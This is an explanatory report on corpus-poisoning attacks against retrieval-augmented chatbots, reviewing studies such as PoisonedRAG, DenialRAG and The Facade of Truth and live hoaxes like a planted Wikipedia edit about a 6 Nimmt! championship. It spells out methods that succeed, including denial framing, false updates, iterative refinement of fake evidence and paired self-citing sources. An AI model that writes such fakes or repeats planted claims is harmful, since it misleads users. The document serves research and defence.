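### PoisonedRAG and the attacker's chosen answer

Zou and colleagues, who counted only the attacker's chosen answers, express the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has M questions, Q_1 to Q_M, and a wanted answer R_i for each, and adds a set of fakes Γ to the corpus D so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

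(1/M) · Σ_i 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) denotes the k passages the retriever picks from the polluted corpus. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker who cannot see the corpus or query the system cannot solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues treat getting the fake passage retrieved and getting the model to give the wanted answer as separate conditions. They test the second by giving a model the fake as its only passage. This approximates real use, where true passages may appear alongside the fake, but a fake that fails on its own is unlikely to succeed when other passages are present.

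GPT-4 wrote about 30 words in support of the false answer. The program checked them and tried again if they failed, taking between one and three attempts on average. An attacker who knows the retriever's weights can also tune the other piece, the opening text that matches the question. On Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with or without this tuning.

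Zou and colleagues also tried each half separately, with five fakes per question and five retrieved passages.

| Text added to the Natural Questions corpus | Share of the top five that was fake | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text only | 100% | 3% |
| False text only | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

The middle row is the closest to a fabricated encyclopedia article, which could not plausibly open with a reader's question. An attacker gets most of the effect just by writing false text on the right subject, but the success rate varies considerably between question sets. False text alone succeeded 100% of the time on HotpotQA, which also draws on Wikipedia, and 57% of the time on MS-MARCO, which is based on web search.

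A larger corpus offered almost no protection. Zou and colleagues built another chatbot on the same 21 million Wikipedia passages Karpukhin and colleagues had used, a corpus nearly eight times the size of the original Natural Questions one, and again added five fakes per question. They tested 100 questions from each of three datasets. The attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items (two points lower than with the smaller corpus), 100% of those from HotpotQA and 94% of those from MS-MARCO.

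An operator would also struggle to notice the attack by looking at other answers. Among 1,000 questions the attacker had not chosen, the fakes reached the top five for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

The success rates near 100% come from tests in which the model saw hardly any true text, because five fake passages can fill all five places. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them fake, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. An agent, a program in which the model chooses what to search for and can search several times, gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three sets. The scoring also slightly overstates success because it counts any reply that contains the false answer. When Zou and colleagues read the replies themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

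GPT-4 resisted the attack no better than the smaller models did. Across eight models, the attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of Natural Questions queries, with GPT-4 at the top of that range. But all eight models dated from 2023 or earlier, so they were already old when Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

### GPT-5 and evidence that improves with each draft

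Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested whether more capable models recognize false passages, either because they know the facts or because they read more critically. The results for GPT-5 and six other models or settings were discouraging.

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on news articles in eight fields, such as health, sport and politics, at three levels of difficulty. The hard claims stay close to the original article and distort it subtly. GPT-4.1 then wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim, which at first read like casual comments on social media. In a second role, GPT-4.1 identified anything that made each piece look inauthentic, and in a third it rewrote the piece to fix those weaknesses. This cycle repeated up to five times.

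One of the false claims is that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. In the first draft of the fake evidence, a commenter is surprised to learn that eclipses affect the internet. After three rounds, the passage describes Chile's national broadcaster interviewing local astronomers about possible interference with satellites. Across the whole set, the average passage grew from 23 words to 51 over those rounds, and the share that named one of five well-known news organisations rose from under 1% to 26.5%.

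The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or lower as correct, because every claim was false.

| Evidence with the hard claims | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| First draft | 99.0% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| After one round | 38.8% | 28.7% | 46.3% |
| After three rounds | 25.6% | 19.6% | 35.0% |
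| After five rounds | 24.6% | 17.9% | 33.0% |

Bad evidence made GPT-5 slightly more accurate, presumably because a flimsy comment in favour of a claim is a reason to doubt it. Rewriting the evidence once reversed this effect. GPT-5 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo throughout, but worse than Llama3-8B, a small open model, once the evidence had improved.

More reasoning did not help either. Wan and colleagues tested Qwen-turbo with step-by-step reasoning on and off. After three rounds, its accuracy on the hard claims was 29.4% with reasoning and 55.0% without. They suspect that a reasoning model builds on whatever premises it is given, and that staying consistent with them overrides what it learned in training. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one model.

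GPT-5 did better in other parts of the test. It still rejected 63% of the easy claims after three rounds. On hard health claims, its average belief was 3.21 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for sport. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter safety training on medical subjects. On 250 pieces of real misinformation from existing collections, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 57.2% after three rounds.

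The test's design makes the fall look worse than it would in a search system. There was no retriever, and the models had to judge each claim using only evidence that supported it. The test also included no true claims, so a model that disbelieved everything would have scored 100%. Believing a national broadcaster's report about an unfamiliar event isn't obviously a mistake. Two human experts, asked not to look anything up, rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible.

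Wan and colleagues chose 800 cases from those in which the evidence had already misled GPT-5. In 29% of these 800, GPT-5 changed its practical advice after seeing the evidence, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. Because of this selection, the 29% is not a rate for all false claims.

Their remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has another model describe the intent behind the evidence and places that description before the evidence as a warning. GPT-5's accuracy on the hard claims rose from 25.6% to 64.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, to 47.5% when GPT-5 did and to 40.5% when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the fakes, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. A more serious worry is that the warning model is instructed to warn about any evidence that implies the claim is true. Honest evidence for a true claim does that too, and the test included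 no true claims, so it does not measure how much good information the warnings would discredit.

### One fake among five passages

A fabricated article would more often be a single false passage among several true ones. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested this situation on eight models, including GPT-5.5. For each of 300 questions, they added one fake passage of at most 100 words to the corpus, and the retriever passed its top five passages to the model. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without the fake.

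Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several ways of writing a fake passage to support the same false answer. For example, the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and the fake passages give 24. The simplest passage only states the false number. Others cite invented authorities for it, or claim that older sources gave 23 and newer records show 24. The method they propose is to mention the right answer and deny it, by calling 23 a common misconception that came from summaries counting a two-part finale as one episode.

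The table gives the share of replies that contained the false answer, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Plain claim | Invented authorities | Denial | False update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 52% | 46% |
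| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 40% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

Larger models generally resist fake passages better. Zhurekbay and colleagues class the last four as frontier models, and every method was less effective against them on average than against the four cheaper ones. Denial fell the most, from 83.5% to 53.2%. When the fake was a plain claim, a denial or an appeal to invented experts, GPT-5.5 left the false answer out of its reply in about six cases out of ten. The small Mistral model did so in one to three cases out of ten.

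Newer models have not always been more resistant, however. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o with every method and on every set of questions. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4o against denials and invented authorities but slightly worse against plain claims.

GPT-5.5's main weakness was the false update, which succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. Zhurekbay and colleagues argue convincingly that a model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, and a stronger model does this better because it knows more, but it cannot check a claim that the facts have changed since. Retrieval is also meant to supply newer facts, as in Lewis and colleagues' test with world leaders. An encyclopedia article that says an old figure has been corrected looks much the same whether or not the correction is real.

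The percentages probably make the stronger models look worse than they are, because a reply counts as a success for the attacker if the false answer appears anywhere in it. A model that wrote "one source gives 24, but the season had 23 episodes" would count as fooled, and a chatbot that discusses conflicting sources will write such sentences more often than one that just answers. But this scoring can't easily explain the gap between denials and false updates, since both kinds of fake passage mention the correct answer and the false one.

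Adding more true passages made little difference to the denial method, at least with small models. Even with 19 true passages beside the fake, the method succeeded 93% of the time against Mistral-7B and 83% against Llama-3.1-8B. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell when the system retrieved more text, but its fake passages only state the false answer, while a denial also gives the model a reason to discount passages that disagree.

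*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found a similar spread between models in a much smaller test of 15 attacks. The attacks succeeded 14 times against Llama 4, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight against GPT-4o and seven against GPT-5.3. Some of them tried to pass on harmful instructions, not only false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated safety rules in just one of the 15. It often acknowledged the planted text without giving the reader anything harmful to act on.

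A model cannot protect itself by rejecting every passage that disagrees with the others, because sources also disagree for good reasons. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this problem. For example, when asked when Michael Jordan was born, a system should give both 1963, for the basketball player, and 1956, for the professor of the same name, but leave out 1998, which comes from an altered passage. The test has 500 such questions, with an average of 5.5 documents each. The best ordinary system, built on Llama3.3-70B, reached an exact-match score of only 32.60. Irrelevant documents and valid answers the system missed also lowered that score, so the fakes explain only part of the shortfall.

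Resistance to fake passages depends partly on the operator's instructions. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added an instruction to evaluate the retrieved passages critically, the share of questions on which plain false claims succeeded against GPT-5.2 fell from 40–66% to 14–19%. For false updates, it fell from 80–91% to 16–37%. Evidently, GPT-5.2 could already produce many of the right answers without the instruction but gave the passage's answer instead.

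## Why hand-written and machine-written fakes both work

Hired workers, a small program that fills gaps in text, and several large language models have all written passages that made question-answering systems less accurate. The most likely explanation is that retrievers and reader models respond mostly to how closely a passage fits the question, and both people and programs can write a false passage that fits.

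### Relevance without truth

Suppose someone asks, "Where was Super Bowl 50 played?" A true 100-word passage contains the sentence "Super Bowl 50 was played on February 7, 2016, at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California." An attacker copies the passage, changes "Levi's Stadium" to "Soldier Field" and adds the copy to the corpus. The fake is careless because it still gives the location as Santa Clara, and Soldier Field is in Chicago.

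For each question word that appears in a passage, BM25 adds this amount to the passage's score:

IDF · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length, A is the average length in the corpus, and k and b are fixed settings. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. "Super", "Bowl", "50" and "played" appear exactly as often in the copy as in the original, and both passages have 100 words, so every quantity in the formula is the same and the two passages get the same score.

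A longer name would barely lower a fake passage's retrieval score. One of the fakes in Pan and colleagues' study moves the game from "Levi's Stadium" to "Bank of America Stadium", which is two words longer. With common BM25 settings (k = 0.9 and b = 0.4) and a passage of average length, two extra words reduce each matching word's contribution to the score by at most 0.4%.

With a dense retriever, the score changes by E_Q(q) · d, where d is the difference between the two passages' vectors. The question doesn't mention a stadium, so the change should be small. The true passage may score slightly higher if the retriever's training examples linked Super Bowl 50 to Levi's Stadium, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

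The true and fake passages no longer tie when the question contains an answer, because BM25 gives a higher rank to the passage that shares more words with the question. The true passage ranks higher for "Was Super Bowl 50 played at Levi's Stadium?" and the fake ranks higher for "Was Super Bowl 50 played at Soldier Field?" Someone who has heard the false claim and wants to check it is therefore more likely to get the fake first.

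Pan and colleagues measured how often this kind of edit reaches the top of the results. With a clean corpus, BM25 ranked a passage with the true answer first for 57.5% of questions. After the targeted attack, which replaced the answers and added about five fakes per real passage, that figure fell to 15.0%, and a passage with a false answer came first for 46.6%. Random ranking of one original and five copies would put the original first about one time in six. When BM25 ranked a passage with either a true or a false answer first, it was the true one about one time in four, so the original had only a small advantage. The figures for ColBERT-V2, the learned retriever, were almost the same (16.9% and 47.3%).

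The workers' fakes ranked first with a false answer for only 7.1% of questions, probably because the workers had rewritten more of the text, including words that the questions shared with the original. But a passage with a false answer reached the top five for 44.6% of questions, and the reader model received all five.

### What makes a reader follow one passage over another

Once both passages have been retrieved, the model has to answer from conflicting text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which features of a text determine the model's answer. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page, they kept the paragraph-sized passage that best matched the question.

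They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. They compared each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and presented every pair in both orders, because the order can affect a model's answer. They tested Llama 2, one of five models in the study, on 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

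In the most useful part of the experiment, another model edited the paragraphs on the "yes" side. Some edits added things that make people trust a text, such as scientific references, further information or a more objective tone. Others made the paragraph more relevant to the question by adding keywords, a direct statement of the answer, or an opening statement that the text was about the question. The researchers also tested a harmless edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with that edit, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the credibility edits made no difference or lowered them.

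This would explain why fakes written by people and by language models both work. Without inventing a reference, a worker can change the date in a real passage and keep it just as relevant, and a language model can write a relevant article to support a false answer.

The result has limits. The five models date from 2023, and GPT-4 already differed from the other four in that its choices did not track the similarity between question and paragraph. Wan, Wallace and Klein also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge credibility only from the wording. Because the questions were contentious, a model that followed the more relevant paragraph was not necessarily wrong.

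### When the source has a name

Language models respond to a source when one is given. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not have learned the right answer in training. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different fictional sources.

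All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. But when the same table from one social media account appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's version. When two accounts shared a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government's version. The repeated text evidently swayed them, since a second account without a second copy had little effect. This fits the earlier corpus test, in which GPT-3.5's crude repetitions were successful.

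Source labels would help little against a fake inside Wikipedia itself, because the true and false passages would both be labelled "Wikipedia". A model that gives more weight to encyclopedias could not use the label to choose between them.

Signs of rigour in the text also influence models more than the 2024 results suggest. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity and one disagreed with the rest. In one scenario, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. When the dissenting source gave only a number, GPT-5.4 picked that source as the most credible 36% of the time. Adding a plausible description of the method raised this to 97%.

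Pradhan and Goley then added impossible statistics. In the retention example, the analyst surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, which is far too small for a sample of that size. GPT-5.4 still chose the source with the impossible statistics 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 84% of the time, although it identified the impossible margin every time it reviewed the claim alone. In the full thread, Opus questioned the figure in only 15% of its recorded reasoning, and still endorsed the source in about two thirds of those cases.

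Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, which chose a source containing it 37% of the time, so the model was evidently responding to more than long words. But a fabricated article with a sensible method and precise false figures could still benefit from the model's susceptibility to technical-sounding text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Current models differ widely in how much they use information about sources. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed, and included how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. The researchers then swapped these track records and changed nothing else. They also varied whether agreeing reports came from independent observations or from a single one. The last two columns below give the resulting change in the models' choices, in percentage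 points.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Track records exchanged | Independence of reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol's answers favored that source every time, while the record had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's answers. The older claim that models overlook credibility is therefore no longer true of all models, but newer models don't necessarily use every kind of evidence well. Whether reports were independent barely affected GPT-6 Sol's answers, even though checking for independence is useful when one attacker may have written several agreeing passages.

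GPT-6 Sol's choices also depended almost entirely on when the reported events happened (99.8 points). This is sensible for a model that has to keep up with the news. It may help explain why a false update, which presents the true answer as out of date, worked so well against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

However, the prompts in these scenarios included track records. A model reading an encyclopedia passage normally gets only a title and some text, so even one that weighs reliability perfectly would have no track record to use.

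### The style and type of the falsehood

The recognisable style of encyclopedia articles may itself make a fake more convincing. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test called MisBench to compare styles and types of falsehood. It contains 431,113 questions, most of them based on single facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The rest need two steps, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born.

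Llama-3-70B wrote all 10,346,712 passages. For each question, it produced one true account and three false ones, each in six styles. About 7.8 million of the passages are false.

Of the three false accounts, the factual conflict replaces the right answer with another of the same kind. The temporal conflict adds dates to the false claim, and Peng and colleagues set those dates in the future so that the models would have learned nothing about the period. The semantic conflict makes the false claim plausible by changing the subject's identity. For example, the French politician Franck Dupont becomes a Nigerian politician of the same name, who could be governor of Taraba State.

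When Peng and colleagues asked models whether a passage was misinformation, they identified the temporal fakes most easily. The figures below are for single-fact questions that the model could answer correctly without help.

| Model | Factual | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2% | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 95.0% | 64.1% |
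| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 77.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.5% | 93.1% | 63.7% |

Semantic fakes were the hardest to detect for several models, but not for GPT-4o or the larger Qwen models. Temporal fakes were easy to detect, while false updates succeeded against GPT-5.5. These results are compatible because a passage about a term of office that has not begun is obviously suspect, whereas a false update describes a correction that could already have happened.

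The differences between models are not very informative, because these scores count only how many false passages a model identified. A model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%. Qwen2.5-3B scored far higher than the 7-billion-weight version from the same family, more likely because it answers "yes" more often than because it detects falsehoods better.

A model that can identify a fake on request may also fail to resist it. In another test, Peng and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly on their own and added one false passage about a single fact. The models kept their original answer less than 20% of the time, counting only replies that gave either that answer or the false one. They did much better when a true passage appeared beside the false one, and larger models did better still. This was a favourable case, though, because the models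 could already answer the questions correctly and could follow the passage that matched their answers.

Text styled as a Wikipedia entry or scientific reference misled models most on questions about single facts, while news reports and confident language did more harm on two-step questions. Peng and colleagues rescaled these results to make the differences visible, so the charts show how the styles rank but not how large the effect is.

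Researchers suggest that formal styles work on simple questions because these styles stay closer to the question's wording. To test this, the researchers measured the longest run of words that each passage shared with its question.

| Style | Average shared run, single-fact questions | Average shared run, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entry | 3.51 | 3.58 |
| Scientific reference | 3.48 | 3.51 |
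| Technical language | 3.45 | 3.42 |
| Confident language | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Blog | 2.76 | 2.48 |
| News report | 2.71 | 2.32 |

The relevance explanation fits the results for single facts. Encyclopedia style may mislead models because it repeats the subject's full name and states the fact directly. If so, style matters largely because it makes the text more relevant to the question. The explanation doesn't fit the results for two-step questions, where news reports shared the fewest words with the question but were still among the most misleading. Another factor must matter there, perhaps that a story connects two facts more naturally than an encyclopedia entry does.

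People probably consult an encyclopedia mostly for single facts, so a forger benefits from its house style. A person can easily get that style by editing a real article, and a language model can produce it on request.

### Do machines favour machine-written text?

Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers favor text written by language models, and named this source bias. Such a bias in retrievers or readers would give machine-written fakes an advantage over hand-written ones.

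Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect with the same material. They took two collections of human-written documents, one scientific (SciFact) and one from Wikipedia (NQ320K), and added versions that Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning. Each question had a correct document in two versions, one human-written and one machine-written. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the retriever ranked each version first.

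| Retriever | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | Wikipedia, human | Wikipedia, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| TAS-B | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever, before relevance training | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after relevance training | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |

ANCE and TAS-B favoured the machine's version, as Dai and colleagues had found. Both had been trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches paired with relevant passages. A version of Contriever without that training favoured human text on both collections, and training it on MS MARCO reversed the bias. Other retrievers without the training favoured human text on one collection and machine text on the other, so the bias towards machine text is not a general property of dense retrieval.

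The gap also narrows further down the ranking. TAS-B's scores for its top five Wikipedia results were 48.8 for human text and 50.0 for machine text, a difference that matters little when the reader model receives all five.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though the difference was not always statistically significant. General-purpose retrievers varied. On the Wikipedia-based Natural Questions collection, BCE strongly favoured human text, BGE slightly favoured machine text, and GTE showed almost no preference.

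Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training examples. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Text by language models differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will therefore score machine text slightly higher.

Their measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the next word. Earlier researchers had proposed low perplexity as the main cause of the bias. Xion and Nejdl found that it matched the retrievers' relevance judgments hardly better than chance, and Huang and colleagues' own correlations between perplexity and retrieval scores are tiny (between −0.021 and −0.033). Fluency alone can explain very little of the bias, and is probably one of several features that relevant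 passages and machine-written ones share.

Fakes can also work without a retrieval bias toward machine-written text. Pan and colleagues' system scored 8.5 points lower with the workers' fakes when it used ColBERT-V2, a retriever trained on MS MARCO, and 4.1 points lower when it used BM25. People had written both the original passages and the changes, so that bias cannot explain the larger loss with ColBERT-V2. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the learned retriever picked revised versions of real articles more often than articles the model had written from scratch, so a close match to the question apparently mattered more than machine style.

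There is less evidence on readers. Schuster and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024) as finding that language models are more likely to rely on generated text when passages conflict. Peng and colleagues link this tendency to similarity and relevance. That would make it a by-product of how the text was written, because a model that writes a passage to answer a particular question tends to keep to that question, while a human-written article also covers other things. A person who wrote with the question in mind could presumably gain the same advantage. In the side-by-side test of rewritten passages, neither people nor the program clearly did better in the 2023 version.

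### Where the author does matter

The largest difference between human and machine authors is cost. The workers in Pan and colleagues' study received one dollar per fake passage and spent five minutes on each. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* puts the price of a 200-word fake written by GPT-3.5 in 2023 at one to four cents, which is 25 to 100 times less.

| | Hired workers | GPT-3.5 in 2023 |
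|---|---|---|
| One fake | $1 | $0.01 to $0.04 |
| 10,000 fakes | $10,000 | $100 to $400 |
| Working time for 10,000 | about 830 hours | a few instructions, then computing time |

The comparison is rough because the human figure leaves out the three graduate students who checked the work, and the machine figure covers only OpenAI's fees. The version of GPT-3.5 used also cost about ten times as much as the model then behind ChatGPT.

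For MisBench, Llama-3-70B took just under 700 hours on four graphics processors to write the 8.3 million texts for the single-fact questions in six styles. That is about 12,000 texts an hour, roughly 1,000 times as many as a person could write at five minutes each.

Cheap text saves an attacker less than a dollar if they only want to change the answer to a single question, and they could write the fake by hand in a few minutes. Extra fakes about the same passage soon stop adding damage. Cheap text is valuable to an attacker who wants to falsify thousands of articles, or who does not know what people will ask and has to cover many possible questions.

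Human authors used to have an advantage in making subtle edits, such as having Tesla work "every day but Sunday". Pan and colleagues suggest that this advantage did not show in 2023 because most of SQuAD's questions are too shallow to reveal it. The Sunday edit would matter only for a question about Tesla's working week. Harder questions might therefore have favoured the human authors.

People had that advantage only while the programs were weak. GPT-4.1 has since written subtle distortions of news articles, with evidence that led GPT-5 to accept most of them. An attacker can now produce subtle fakes without paying a person to write them.

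## A live Wikipedia edit and a champion who never existed

In the experiments so far, researchers kept their fakes in private copies of Wikipedia or in a model's prompt, out of reach of real editors and users. In 2026 the security engineer Ron Stoner described a cruder test that used the live Wikipedia and chatbots that search the web.

### The 6 Nimmt! world champion

6 Nimmt! is a German card game that came out in 1994. Stoner invented a world championship for it and claimed to have won. The event supposedly took place in Munich in January 2025, with players from more than twenty countries. To support the story, Stoner bought the web address 6nimmt.com for about $12 and published a press release there that a language model had written. Stoner then added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release. This all took about twenty minutes.

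Stoner then asked a few chatbots, "Can you tell me who the 6nimmt world champion is?" and reports that they repeated the invented title. The write-up includes screenshots of three replies, but its text refers to the systems only as "frontier LLMs", without product names or version numbers. In one reply, the chatbot also offered to explain how players qualify for what it called "a surprisingly serious tournament circuit".

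Stoner said the edit had been up since early 2025. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language models* (2026) covered the test on 29 April 2026, so the false paragraph apparently lasted more than a year. It disappeared within minutes of Stoner's account going online. Under Wikipedia's rules, a press release does not count as proof of such a claim, so any editor who had followed the citation could have removed the paragraph earlier. Soon after the disclosure, Claude Opus 4.7 answered a question about the reigning champion with a link to Stoner's account and a warning about a possible hoax.

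Stoner chose the game partly in the belief that it had no world championship for the false claim to contradict. That belief was most likely wrong, because Amigo, the game's publisher, appears to have run one since at least 2024. Martin Hardekopf of Germany won it in Stuttgart that year and in Barcelona in 2025. The "tournament circuit" may also have been real, since players have to qualify in their own countries. If the championship was real, the question had a true answer, and the chatbots either did not find it or ranked Stoner's above it. That makes the result a little more striking than Stoner thought, although information about an obscure tournament would carry little weight against a paragraph in the English Wikipedia.

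### Two documents, one author

Stoner's explanation is that the two documents backed each other up. The Wikipedia paragraph cites the website, which carries the same claim, so a chatbot that retrieves both has two texts that agree, one of them from a well-regarded encyclopedia. But the paragraph's only source is the press release, and Stoner was behind both.

Suppose a reader gives the title a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report like this is nine times as likely to appear if the title is real as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. A second, independent report would raise them to 81 to 4, or 95%. If the second report only copies the first, the odds should stay at 9 to 4, so a model that treats the copy as independent ends up 95% sure on evidence that supports 69%. Even 69% is too high in this case, because the original report is a press release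 from the person who claims the title.

Wikipedia editors call a related problem citogenesis, a word from the web comic xkcd. An outside publication repeats a false statement from Wikipedia, and an editor then cites that publication as proof of the statement. Stoner instead wrote the outside publication before adding the false statement to Wikipedia.

Schuster and colleagues' test with a repeated table showed that language models are prone to this kind of double counting. Stoner's result fits that pattern but cannot confirm it, because the website or the Wikipedia edit might have been enough on its own, and Stoner did not report testing them separately.

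The Wikipedia edit may not have been essential. In SEJeff's thread *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News discussion of the test, the programmer Simon Willison recalled naming a humpback whale in a Californian harbour in September 2024. Chatbots with web search called the whale Teresa T for a few weeks, based only on a blog post and the caption of a YouTube video. However, Willison's blog has many readers, which probably helped it in search results, while 6nimmt.com was an unknown site with one post. The Wikipedia edit may have given Stoner's claim the prominence that Willison's blog already had.

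### Questions with no true answer online

The whale had no established name, and hardly anyone had written about the 6 Nimmt! championship. Such gaps help an attacker for the same reason that a scarcity of true text did in the tests with COVID-19 news, and the model is also unlikely to have learned the answer in training. Stoner estimated that a search for the champion finds perhaps ten meaningful sources online.

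Participants in the Hacker News thread made the same point. One wrote that it is much easier to convince a model that you are king of a fictional country than president of the United States. Another would have been more impressed if someone had persuaded a chatbot that the United States won the 2023 World Cup. By the same reasoning, a newly invented accusation is more dangerous than an attempt to rewrite a well-documented event, because anyone who checks the accusation will find only the accuser's own pages.

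Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes BBC reporter Thomas Germain's account of publishing a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Germain ranked himself first and based the list on an imaginary championship in South Dakota, so there was no true ranking for AI systems to find. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The systems that repeated it must have found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because developers do not train and release a new model within a day.

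Such answers can change quickly once people write about them. In Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title only after further prompting and dismissed it as the product of a single misleading or humorous source. By then, it had found several follow-ups about the experiment. Publicity can also add errors. After Willison commented on Hacker News, a Google summary credited Willison with describing the whale's name as a way to create a "championship that doesn't exist", a phrase from the title of Stoner's story.

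Nobody can repeat these tests under the original conditions, because the web now contains articles exposing each hoax and the companies keep changing their models and the search systems behind them. Each test also involved only one or a few questions, and a chatbot might have answered differently on another day. The tests show that commercial systems have repeated planted claims, but not how often this happens.

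Several people in the thread objected that the problem has little to do with language models, since anyone who looked up the champion on Google would have found the same pages and had no reason to doubt them. This is partly right, but a person who visited 6nimmt.com would have seen a website with a single post and might have wondered why it existed. Someone reading a chatbot's answer wouldn't see such clues without following the links.

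### A disease that its own papers call invented

An open admission does not always stop a false claim. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts introduced the disease on 15 March 2024, and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) followed on 26 April and 6 May. The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the website Mind Matters quotes the statement that "this entire paper is made up".

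OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the systems that presented the disease as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot was doing so in April 2024. At most one of the preprints was online by then, so the blog posts may have been enough to mislead it. The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word* adds that Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000.

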